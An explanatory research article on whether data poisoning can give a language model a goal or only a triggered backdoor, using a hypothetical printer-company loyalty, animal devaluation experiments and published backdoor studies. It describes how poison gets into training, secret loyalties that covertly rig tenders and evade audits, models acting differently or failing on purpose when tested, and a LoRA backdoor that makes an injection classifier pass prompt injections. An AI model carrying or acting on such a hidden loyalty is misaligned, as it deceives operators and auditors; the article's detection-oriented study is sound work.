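# Can Data Poisoning Give a Language Model a Goal, or Only a Triggered Response?

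## Triggered responses, broad dispositions and goals

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. In an early demonstration in 2017, researchers put digital stickers on training pictures of stop signs, which taught an image classifier to misread signs that carried a sticker. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from there to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

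Most of this research concerns backdoors. A model with a hidden backdoor answers normally until a particular cue appears, then gives the response that the attacker chose. Poisoning might also have a less predictable effect, in which the model learns a goal, such as the commercial success of some company, and pursues it in situations for which the attacker never wrote an example. Whether poisoning can do that depends on how training works and on what should count as a goal.

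### How training works, and where poison gets in

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, billions of numbers that developers set in stages, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text from the web, books and code, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations, each of which pairs a request with a response worth imitating. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers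 call the stages after pretraining post-training.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, the adapter. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by

W + (α/r)·BA

in which B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α is a scaling constant. At r = 16, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 keeps its 16.8 million frozen numbers, and the adapter adds about 131,000, less than one percent. A small team can therefore implant a behavior in a large open model and study it. The convenience has a cost in realism, because an adapter trained on one narrow set of examples is a different thing from a developer's full training run, in which any poison would sit among a great mass of ordinary data.

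An attacker's opportunities depend on the stage of training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes pretraining as the stage open to outsiders, since anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect. But outsiders have little control, because the developer's filters may discard the text, or the text may survive and not have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" and doubt that it suits anything as precise as a hidden loyalty, though they leave the question open. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so an attacker there usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. However, some post-training data are public, and where a developer trains on user feedback, outsiders could coax bad answers out of the model and then rate them highly.

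Fendley and colleagues use "data poisoning" for cases in which the victim trains the model with their own procedure, and "model poisoning" for cases in which the attacker also alters the procedure and hands over the finished model. Experiments can blur this distinction. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a hidden loyalty to a politician into open models, using a training objective with an extra term that kept the models close to their original behavior on ordinary conversation. An attacker who can only insert examples into someone else's dataset cannot add such a term.

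### Trigger, payload and attack success rate

A backdoor's trigger is the cue that sets it off, and its payload is what the model then does. Neither has to be a fixed string. Fendley and colleagues separate concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from triggers based on a property of the text, such as its syntax or subject. They divide payloads the same way. An attacker can require one particular word in the output, or any output that contains an insult. A backdoor can thus produce varied text in response to varied prompts and still do only what the attacker specified.

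Researchers usually report how well a backdoor works as an attack success rate. Let T be the operation that puts the trigger into a prompt, f the model, and φ a check that returns 1 if the output contains the payload and 0 if it does not. Over n test prompts,

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ φ( f( T(xᵢ) ) ).

An attack success rate of 95 percent means that the model produced the payload on 95 of every 100 triggered prompts. A model that produces the payload on every prompt, with or without the trigger, would score 100 percent, so researchers also measure how often the payload appears without the trigger. They also measure what Fendley and colleagues call clean performance, meaning how well the model still does on data without poison. The attacker, or the researcher in the attacker's role, writes the check φ in advance, so the attack success rate would not register a way of serving the attacker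 that nobody had anticipated.

### Company X and the tender

Suppose a developer is building an office assistant, and someone poisons its training data to favor company X, which sells printers. In each added example, a user asks which printer to buy and the answer recommends X. Training on these examples could leave the model with any of the following.

- A **triggered response** is a behavior that the training data fix and that the model gives when its trigger appears. The question about printers sets it off, and the recommendation comes out.
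- A **broad disposition** is a tendency that shows in many situations but does not choose means to an end. The model has become fond of X, roughly as a person may be fond of a football club.
- A **goal** is a state of affairs for whose sake the model chooses its actions, so that the actions change when the outcome or the available means change. Here the state of affairs is that X sells more printers.

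| | Triggered response | Broad disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt: which printer to buy | Recommends X | Recommends X | Recommends X |
| The same question, reworded | Recommends X if the model learned the topic as its trigger; gives an ordinary answer if it learned the wording | Recommends X | Recommends X |
| A task absent from the data: drafting a tender for printers | Writes an ordinary tender | Speaks well of X, perhaps names it as a good supplier, whether or not this helps X | Writes requirements that X meets and its rivals do not, and leaves out the name |

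All three implants give the same answer to the trained prompt, so a perfect attack success rate on that prompt doesn't distinguish them. Rewording the prompt helps less than one might expect, because a trigger can be a topic. A model that reacts to any question about buying printers will give the implanted answer to every paraphrase without having a goal.

The tender is more informative because it calls for a document rather than a recommendation, and open praise for one bidder could get the tender thrown out. A model that only has a disposition to favor X may praise it anyway, but a model with the goal of X winning has a reason not to mention X and to write requirements that suit it. For instance, if X is the only bidder with a local workshop, the model could require repairs within 24 hours. If X closed the workshop, the same goal would give the model a reason to drop that requirement and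 look for another that favors X.

One suspicious tender would not show whether the model has a goal of favoring X. If the poison left X's product sheet prominent in what the model has learned about printers, the model might copy X's specifications into the requirements just because they are familiar. To distinguish a goal from familiarity, an experimenter has to vary the facts and see whether the drafting changes accordingly, as in the behavioral tests in the next section.

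### Two dimensions

The three implants are easier to classify with a scheme from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026). A model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary from the research organization Forethought, the paper places such loyalties on two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from responding to a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to continuously assessing the context. Action breadth ranges from a single action specified beforehand to actions that the model selects by its own judgment.

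The simplest backdoor has a narrow trigger and a narrow action. If the printer poison made the model react to the whole topic of office equipment, the trigger would be broader but the action would stay the same. Conversely, a model could behave impeccably until it received a password and then use all its ability to look for ways to help X. Such a model has a goal, even though it pursues that goal only after a narrow trigger. Lamerton and Roger describe the field as a single spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors to secret loyalties, which has no obvious place for this case.

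A model can have a broad disposition without having a goal. One that had taken on a boastful or malicious persona would show it in many situations and forms, and would score high on both dimensions without aiming at any outcome. The term "secret loyalty" does not settle whether a model has a goal either, since an undisclosed, fixed recommendation of X also advances X's interests. The dimensions describe where an implant shows itself and how much latitude the model has, but not whether the model uses that latitude to bring about an outcome.

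### What a goal requires

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that secret loyalties differ in kind from standard backdoors. In a standard backdoor, the attacker settles at training time both what the model will do and when. The model needs only an association between cue and response, which the post compares to a reflex. In a full secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, and the model must work out what to do and when in each case. In the tender example, the model must represent who X is and what would benefit it, recognize that a procurement document is an opportunity, judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery, and choose a means that suits the case. Even a sophisticated backdoor triggered by a topic falls short of this, according to the post, because the attacker has still specified the behavior.

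The post therefore infers that a loyalty that generalizes probably takes more poisoned data than a backdoor. A commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that a large model already knows who the well-known organizations are, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave. One can show this by telling a model in its prompt that it is secretly loyal to some party. Pretraining text is full of advertisers, propagandists and disaffected employees with hidden agendas, so the commenter thinks the poison has to teach the model almost nothing beyond linking a familiar pattern of behavior to a cue.

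The author's reply conceded the point about knowledge but not the one about motivation. The revised argument is that the hard part is getting a model to pursue the principal's interests through training data alone, in settings far from the examples. That seems the right point to disagree about, because prompting a model with "you are loyal to X" shows that it can act on a stated goal, but not that training it on many printer recommendations would give it the same goal. The commenter suspected that little fine-tuning would be needed and thought the best way to find out was to do the training.

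Lamerton and Roger provide limited evidence that a narrow loyalty takes more training data than a fixed backdoor. They trained both with the same adapter set-up. The backdoor fired every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to appear in roughly 70 percent of the cases where it should. Many of those conversations taught the model when not to show the loyalty, so the ratio overstates how much data the loyalty alone needed. The later discussion of implanted favoritism considers whether this loyalty amounts to a goal.

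Banerjee and Aarne sort implants into systematic bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties, much as this report does, but they hold that the last two differ mainly in the capability of the model. In their view, the attacker's method might be identical, and data that produce a simple bias in today's model might produce strategic behavior in a more capable one. They judged that current models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf. But scheming requires more than having a goal in the sense defined above, since a model could choose tender clauses for X's benefit without planning to deceive its developers or outlast their tests.

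A footnote in the LessWrong post calls the distinction somewhat fuzzy, since a model could first write out a goal as text, by association, and then carry out what it had written. A reader of a related post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, objected that language models lack the continuity over time that loyalty requires in people. Both problems are smaller if "goal" refers to a pattern in behavior. If the model changes the clauses to benefit X whenever the facts change, it is pursuing a goal in the relevant sense, even if it first wrote the goal out as text or has no memory of earlier tenders.

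### What it changes for someone searching

Someone who suspects a backdoor can look for the shortcut from trigger to payload. Neural Cleanse, a method for classifiers, computes the smallest change that would push inputs into each possible label, and flags any label for which that change is unusually small. The searcher doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand, and can check a candidate by running the model on an input that contains it and reading the output. This approach is harder to apply to a goal. If the model acts when it judges the moment favorable, no fixed feature of the input leads to a fixed output, and there may be no shortcut to find.

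A searcher has fewer candidates to check when looking for a planted loyalty than when looking for a trigger, because almost anything can be a trigger but only so many parties have the means and motive to plant a loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider at the leading AI companies. These are one author's rough estimates. Checking each party also takes a lot of work, because the searcher needs many different tasks in which that party has a stake, and comparison cases with other parties to separate favoritism from noise. A test that only asked the office assistant which printer to buy might detect the poisoning but misjudge how broadly it affects the assistant's behavior.

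A broad disposition is easier to find than a triggered response, at least if it is strong and the searcher asks about the right subject. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias straightforward to detect by repeated questioning, because it appears without a trigger. A bias toward one printer company would also appear without a trigger, but fewer people would think to look for it.

Another way to look for loyalty is to search the training data. If loyalty takes more poisoned examples than a backdoor does, filters have more chances to catch them, and examples that teach a model to serve X might have to mention X. The LessWrong post makes this argument but qualifies it, because experimenters have since passed a liking for a country to a model through data from which they had removed every overt reference to that country. The post also suggests looking inside the model for signs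 that it considered acting in X's favor and decided against it, but describes such methods as still largely aspirational.

A careful attacker will also want to test the model before relying on it, because training may have produced something other than what the attacker intended, such as a preference for large suppliers in general. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats this as somewhat reassuring, since a loyalty that the attacker can verify must leave some detectable sign. But the attacker knows which company to ask about, and which password to type if there is one, while an auditor may not.

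## Behavioral tests that separate a goal from a conditioned response

Psychologists who study animals had to tell goals from conditioned responses long before language models existed. A rat that has earned food by pressing a lever will press it again the next day. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that the lever brings it, or because the lever has become a cue that triggers pressing. As long as nothing changes, both explanations predict the same behavior. Similarly, a triggered response, a broad disposition and a goal would all lead the office assistant to recommend company X's printers.

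### Outcome devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by making the rats averse to the food after they had learned to earn it.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which arrived whatever they did.
2. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the other food. They did this by pairing the food with an injection that made the rats ill.
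3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.
4. In later tests the rats could earn food again, and these tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In step 3, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control rats. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. The averse rats also could not have learned by pressing that the lever now led to something disgusting, because they had not earned the food since developing the aversion. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever brings that food with how little they now valued it.

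The unrewarded test matters because even an animal acting purely from habit would press less after earning the food it had learned to dislike a few times. For example, the rats with an aversion in *Stimulus control of habits* pressed as much as the others in the unrewarded test, but pressed less when the pellets came back.

Reinforcement learning theory puts the two kinds of control into formulas. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish agents that plan with an internal model of the world from agents that store the value of each action. A planning agent computes the value of action a in situation s when it has to choose:

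Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, R is the reward there, V is the worth of what follows, and γ discounts the future. An agent without a world model keeps a stored number for each action and corrects it after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward received and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in five and a pellet is worth 10, so that a press is worth 2 (all invented numbers, ignoring later rewards). After the illness a pellet is worth −10. The planning agent recomputes the value of a press as −2 and stops. The other agent's stored value is still 2, and it keeps pressing until experience corrects the number. With η = 0.1, one spoiled pellet lowers the value to 0.8. A press that brings nothing lowers it only to 1.8,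 and does so in the control group as well, which is why the comparison between groups is informative.

### When overtraining turns a goal into a habit

Adams first reported the classic finding that long training turns a goal-directed action into a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of replications in which moderately trained animals responded to devaluation and overtrained animals did not. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, describe the benefit of habits as computational. A stored response saves computation when the best action stays the same for a long time, but planning is worth the extra computation when the best action keeps changing.

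Later evidence is less consistent. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had earned alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it if they had drunk some just before the test. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found the reverse of the usual order early in training, when rats ignored devaluation after two and eight sessions but responded to it after sixteen. The reward schedule also seems to matter, since animals stay sensitive to the outcome's value for longer when pressing faster reliably earns more.

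Habits have been just as hard to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to induce them through extensive training and failed each time, as reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. *The evaluation of devaluation*, a 2026 paper, suggests that a faulty procedure produced the apparent habits in one widely used human experiment. If the procedure never made the reward worthless to the participants, they had good reason to keep responding.

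Animals can also fail to act on a new value that they have, in a sense, already learned. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution, then made them ill. The next day, the rats performed the first action as often as before, but performed the second, which was closer to the reward, less often. In a second experiment, the rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again after the illness. An action several steps away from the outcome can therefore look like a habit only because the animal has not yet found out how bad the outcome has become.

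In poisoned models, also, adding more copies of an example does not necessarily make the behavior more reflex-like. A behavior that persists after devaluation counts as a triggered response only if the experimenter has shown that the devaluation registered.

### Devaluation for language-model agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes running the devaluation experiment on a language-model agent to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients with the disorder keep responding for rewards that have become worthless, and psychologists disagree on whether the cause is weak goal-directed control or overly strong habits. If one of these faults produced the same pattern in an agent, that would show that the fault is sufficient to produce it.

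In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. The experimenters train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the test, for the same reason that the rats got no food. If goal-directed control is weak, both copies should ignore the devaluation and know little about which response earns what. If habit is too strong, only the extensively trained copy should ignore the devaluation. In that case, it should still know which response earns what, and silencing the pathway from cue to response inside the network should make it sensitive to the devaluation again.

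Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the silencing test. They point out that devaluation tasks are simple and that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so behavior alone is weak evidence of how the agent solved it. But the silencing test requires a network whose goal-directed and habitual parts can be separated, and nobody has shown that this is true of a large language model.

They also propose a control called a told copy, which is the model from before the training, given the training examples or a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading the material was enough to produce the behavior. If it does not, the training added something, provided that the told copy can use such a description on some other task. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that gave machines psychiatric labels or induced comparable states, and found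 none that had run this control.

Giving an unpoisoned copy of the model the printer recommendations in its prompt would help resolve the dispute over how much the poison must teach. If that copy began to write tenders that suited X, the result would support the LessWrong commenter's argument, because pretraining would already have supplied most of the pattern.

The rat pressed and got food, but a model poisoned with fixed examples never experiences a sale. It only learns to make certain text more probable, so any connection it makes between recommending X and X's revenue has to come from what it already knew or from what the examples mention. Poisoned examples that show only the recommendation seem more likely to produce a conditioned response than a goal, though this is a guess from the set-up. The experimenter also has no equivalent of the rat's food to spoil. Instead, they have to guess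 what outcome the model might be pursuing, then change the facts so that the trained behavior no longer brings it about.

### A battery of tests for an implanted behavior

Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example recommends X's printers, and the experimenter suspects it has the goal of increasing X's printer sales. Six kinds of test can provide evidence for or against this.

One test is to **devalue or reverse the outcome**. The experimenter adds a news item to the assistant's background documents saying that X has sold its printer business, including the brand name, to another company, and that the products, prices and support stay the same. Buying an X-branded printer no longer adds to X's sales, so the assistant should stop favoring the brand if it was acting for X's benefit, and continue if it has only learned to produce the name. A document could also reverse the outcome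 by showing that X loses money on every printer it sells. A model whose goal was X's prosperity would then steer buyers elsewhere, while one whose goal was simply to increase X's sales would not. If the experimenter guesses the wrong goal, the model may have no reason to change its behavior, and a real goal will look like a conditioned response.

**Remove the trained means.** The poisoned examples taught the assistant to name X in its answers, so the experimenter sets a task in which it cannot. The tender is such a task if the office forbids brand names in tenders. This test covers a gap in devaluation, because some stored strategies pass devaluation without any planning. Mugan and colleagues describe one, the successor representation, in which the agent stores how often it expects to reach each later situation s̃ from the present one, a table M(s, s̃). It then computes

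V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) · R(s̃)

An agent that uses a successor representation adjusts at once when a reward changes, because it needs only the new reward values, R. It adjusts slowly when an action starts leading somewhere else, because its table of expected future states, M, is then out of date. A model that finds a new way to benefit X when the old one is blocked is doing something a successor representation does badly.

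One test requires a step that is useful only as a means to the goal. For example, only registered suppliers may bid, X is not registered, and the assistant can fill in the registration form. The poisoned data did not include filling in forms, and doing so does not praise X. In the matched control, the task is the same but X is already registered, so the form serves no purpose. A model that fills in the form in both cases is probably reacting to X's name on a document.

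**One test varies the stakes and the risk.** The experimenter changes a printer order from one unit to five thousand, or adds that a lawyer will check every requirement for bias. A model with a goal has reason to try harder when more is at stake and to hold back when an attempt is likely to backfire. Psychologists measure motivation in people similarly, by raising the work required for a fixed reward and noting when the person gives up.

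**One test is to hold out whole categories of situation**, meaning kinds of task absent from the poisoned data, such as planning the office budget, summarizing a report that criticizes X, or advising an employee who is choosing between job offers. Some of these tasks should affect X's sales and some should not, because a model with the goal of increasing those sales has no reason to act on it in tasks that don't affect them. The experimenter should also change the format, since Schulz and Scheuber warn that a trained state may appear only with its dataset's layout or wording. Researchers used held-out cases on a model trained to satisfy the automatic graders used in training (see hidden objectives).

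In a **beneficiary swap**, the experimenter exchanges the names of X and a rival, Z, throughout a prompt and changes nothing else, so that Z now has the local workshop and X has the cheaper ink. If the assistant still requires repairs within 24 hours, it was either giving sensible advice or copying familiar text. If it replaces that requirement with a limit on ink costs, the drafting followed X's interests. The later discussion of implanted favoritism covers beneficiary swaps in models with an implanted loyalty.

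| Test | Triggered response | Broad disposition | Goal (X sells more printers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has sold its printer business | Still recommends the brand | Probably still speaks well of X | Stops favoring the brand |
| The tender may not name brands | Writes an ordinary tender, or names X anyway | Praises X where it can, with no plan | Writes requirements that suit X |
| X must register before it can bid | Ignores the form | Ignores it, or fills it in whether needed or not | Fills it in only when X needs it |
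| Larger order, or a lawyer's review | Same rate as before | Little change | More effort for the larger order, more caution under review |
| Tasks of a kind absent from the data | Ordinary answers, unless the trigger is broad | Liking for X shows, whether or not it helps X | Acts where X's sales are affected |
| Names of X and Z exchanged | Recommends X | Praises X | Changes the requirements to suit X's new strengths |

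Some rows give stronger evidence of a goal than others. A lawyer's review might make any model more careful, poisoned or not, and a model that is only fond of X might happen to praise it in a way that helps X. The strongest evidence is a model that does something seemingly unrelated to X, such as filling in the form, when this helps X, and stops when it no longer does.

### A worked example with invented numbers

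Suppose an experimenter writes 200 printer-buying tasks and gives them to one clean model and two poisoned ones, first as they are and then with the news that X has sold its printer business. Graders who don't know which model or prompt version produced an answer mark whether it favors X's brand. All the numbers below are invented.

| Model | Favors the brand before | Favors the brand after | Fall, with 95% interval |
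|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 of 200 (25%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 points (2 to 18) |
| Poisoned A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 152 of 200 (76%) | 4 points (−4 to 12) |
| Poisoned B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 points (42 to 58) |

With a share p₁ of n prompts before and p₂ after, the interval for the fall is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For model B, the square root is √(0.0008 + 0.00105) ≈ 0.043, which gives 50 points plus or minus about 8. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but the tasks are the same before and after, so a paired analysis would usually give a narrower interval.

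A baseline is necessary because the clean model's share also fell. A brand that has just changed hands may be a slightly worse buy, so ordinary good advice accounts for about 10 of the 50 points that model B lost. The remaining 40 points have an interval of roughly 29 to 51. Model A's fall is compatible with zero and with a small real effect of up to 12 points. To halve the width of that interval, the experimenter would need 800 prompts, each a separate task, because 800 rewordings of ten tasks carry much less information than the formula assumes.

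Model A looks like a triggered response, or a strong disposition, but only if it understood the news. The experimenter could check by asking it who profits when someone buys an X-branded printer. If it answers X, the devaluation failed and the table provides no evidence about a goal. A third set of prompts with the same news about Z, equivalent to Adams and Dickinson's control group, would show whether any mention of a takeover changes the recommendations.

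Model B has passed one test. It may have the goal, or it may have learned "recommend X where X is a printer maker," a condition that no longer held after the news. Testing it with the tender and the registration form would help show which.

### How researchers have measured goal-directedness

General measures of goal-directedness in language models use goals that the experimenter states openly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it or because it doesn't apply itself, and they wanted to measure only the second. Their score is

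GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

where E[R] is the model's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of random actions, and E[R*] is the result the model would reach if it used its measured abilities in full. A score of 1 means full use of those abilities, even if the model does the task badly, and 0 means no better than chance.

The hard part is estimating E[R*]. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, which the model could measure as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a subtask, it only had to state the height of a single block, and they recorded its errors. To estimate E[R*], they then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. To use invented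 numbers, if random choice gave 15 centimeters, the model's measuring skill would have allowed 17, and the model built 16, it would score 0.5. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and distracting text.

In tests run in the spring of 2025, most of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, and a prompt urging the model to try hard helped only somewhat. Two further tests based on persistence, one counting measurements and one recording whether the model rebuilt a tower after it fell, ranked the models in a broadly similar order.

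Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the goal in the prompt, not any goal that fine-tuning has left in the model. An experimenter could adapt the ratio to a suspected implant by counting how often X wins in simulated tenders. The clean model would provide the baseline, and a copy openly instructed to favor X would provide the estimate of full ability. As a hypothetical example, if X won 25 percent of tenders written by the clean model, 75 percent by the instructed copy and 65 percent by the poisoned model, the ratio would be 40/50, or 0.8. A high ratio would not prove a goal, since a disposition that happens to help X would also raise it.

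In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent takes a step for the sake of a later one. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a text version of a grid with walls, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

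Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. In a third grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs overall, compared with 75.5 percent in a matched grid without a key. They suggest that the agent learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

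The agent picked up the key in every run with the locked door and in 17 percent of runs without it. The first result alone would have looked like textbook means-end behavior, but some of it may have been attraction to keys. Together, the results support a goal as the main explanation and an association as a contributing one. Poisoned models are likely to show similar mixtures, so it would be a mistake to fit every implant into just one column of the table.

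### What behavior cannot settle

A model may have a goal but lack the ability to pursue it. It might want X to win but fail to see that a repair deadline would help, so its tenders would look ordinary. The copy with open instructions helps check for this. If that copy cannot write an X-friendly tender either, an ordinary tender from the poisoned model is not evidence that it lacks the goal. Arghal and colleagues faced the same problem with an agent moving through grids. They trained a small classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the agent's picture of where it, the walls and the goal were. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the reconstructions were imprecise, and changing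 the activity at single layers did not reliably change the agent's moves.

A large enough set of learned responses can also imitate a goal. Ten rules of the form "if X has a local workshop, require fast repairs" would get a model through many of the tests above, and a long enough list of rules could pass any finite set of tests. This explanation becomes less plausible when tests combine facts, because ten yes-or-no facts about the suppliers already make 1,024 combinations, more than a poisoned dataset of a few hundred examples can contain. A model that handles new combinations, and kinds of facts that no example mentioned, must be using something more general than the list. Arghal and colleagues note that behavior can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including that the agent behaves optimally and generalizes perfectly, which language models are unlikely to satisfy.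 Whether the model has a goal or a set of rules may matter little in the cases already tested, but it matters in new cases, where a goal would lead the model to act and the rules might not apply.

A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, when that serves those goals. A devaluation prompt is fairly easy to recognize as a test, since few offices would attach a bulletin about who owns a printer brand. Recognition can also produce a false positive. Schulz and Scheuber recall that human participants who work out what result an experimenter expects can produce it, and a model that has read about devaluation experiments might cut its recommendations because the bulletin makes the expected response obvious.

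Schulz and Scheuber offer a check for false positives that needs no access to the model's internals. Before running the experiment, the experimenter shows the prompts to models from other developers and asks them to predict the result. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read trauma stories and fell after it read relaxation texts. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the study could not distinguish an anxious state from a likely continuation of the text. If outside models likewise predicted that any assistant would drop the brand after reading the bulletin, model B's 50-point fall would be weaker evidence of a goal. The check does not help with a model that hides its goal, because such a model would be expected to show no sign of it during the test.

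## Backdoors with an attacker-chosen trigger and response

In most backdoor experiments, researchers choose both the trigger and the response in advance, but the trained model may also react to cues the attacker never used, or carry the response into tasks where the wording of the poisoned examples does not fit.

### A phrase that worked across tasks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed early on that a trigger planted during instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once) can work in tasks the attacker never poisoned. They trained on ten classification datasets and poisoned five of them, using a film character's name as the trigger. The poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned the character but had positive labels. The researchers then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks absent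 from training. After training with 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8 percent of these texts positive.

The response also generalized somewhat. Across thirteen tasks, from product reviews to insults and hate speech, the model picked the favorable label even though that label differed between tasks. This looks more like a liking for the character than a memorized word. But each prompt defined the task and gave two worked examples, and the model had only a few labels to choose from.

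In a second experiment, every poisoned example gave the trigger phrase as its answer, with the aim of making the model fail at any task that mentioned the phrase. The trigger again carried over to new tasks, but instead of repeating the phrase, the poisoned model often returned a single character. Its answers averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Spreading the poison over more tasks made the attack much stronger. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. The same number of examples spread over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

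### Which part of the trigger the model learns

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, mapped the boundaries of a trigger in more detail. The adapters classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to override an AI system's instructions. Lelle trained them on 546 ordinary examples, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each poisoned example was an injection labeled "benign" and preceded by a citation of one section of a numbered internet standard. With 25 such examples added, an adapter classified all 60 injections in the test set as benign when the citation preceded them. Its accuracy on the unaltered test prompts was 95.7 percent, the same as a clean adapter's.

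To find out what the adapters had learned to react to, Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the test injections. The prefixes fell into 10 categories, including other citations from the same series of standards, citations of other bodies' standards in the same format, section numbers alone, legal references and random rare phrases. The results contradicted Lelle's expectation that the adapter would learn the structure, something like "any technical authority followed by a numbered section," which Lelle thought a small adapter could encode more compactly than an exact string. The table shows the percentage of injections that got through, for one adapter at each amount of poison.

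| Prefix | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained citation | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Same series, other numbers or sections | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| Same series, no section number | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
| Other bodies' standards, same format | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Section number alone | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The adapter had learned to react to the name of the series. Dropping the section number made little difference, while changing the name and keeping the format mostly disabled the backdoor. The table also shows that the trigger became less specific as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 20 examples, the exact citation worked about twice as often as related citations, and with 25 they worked almost equally often. The adapter's response to the trigger stayed the same.

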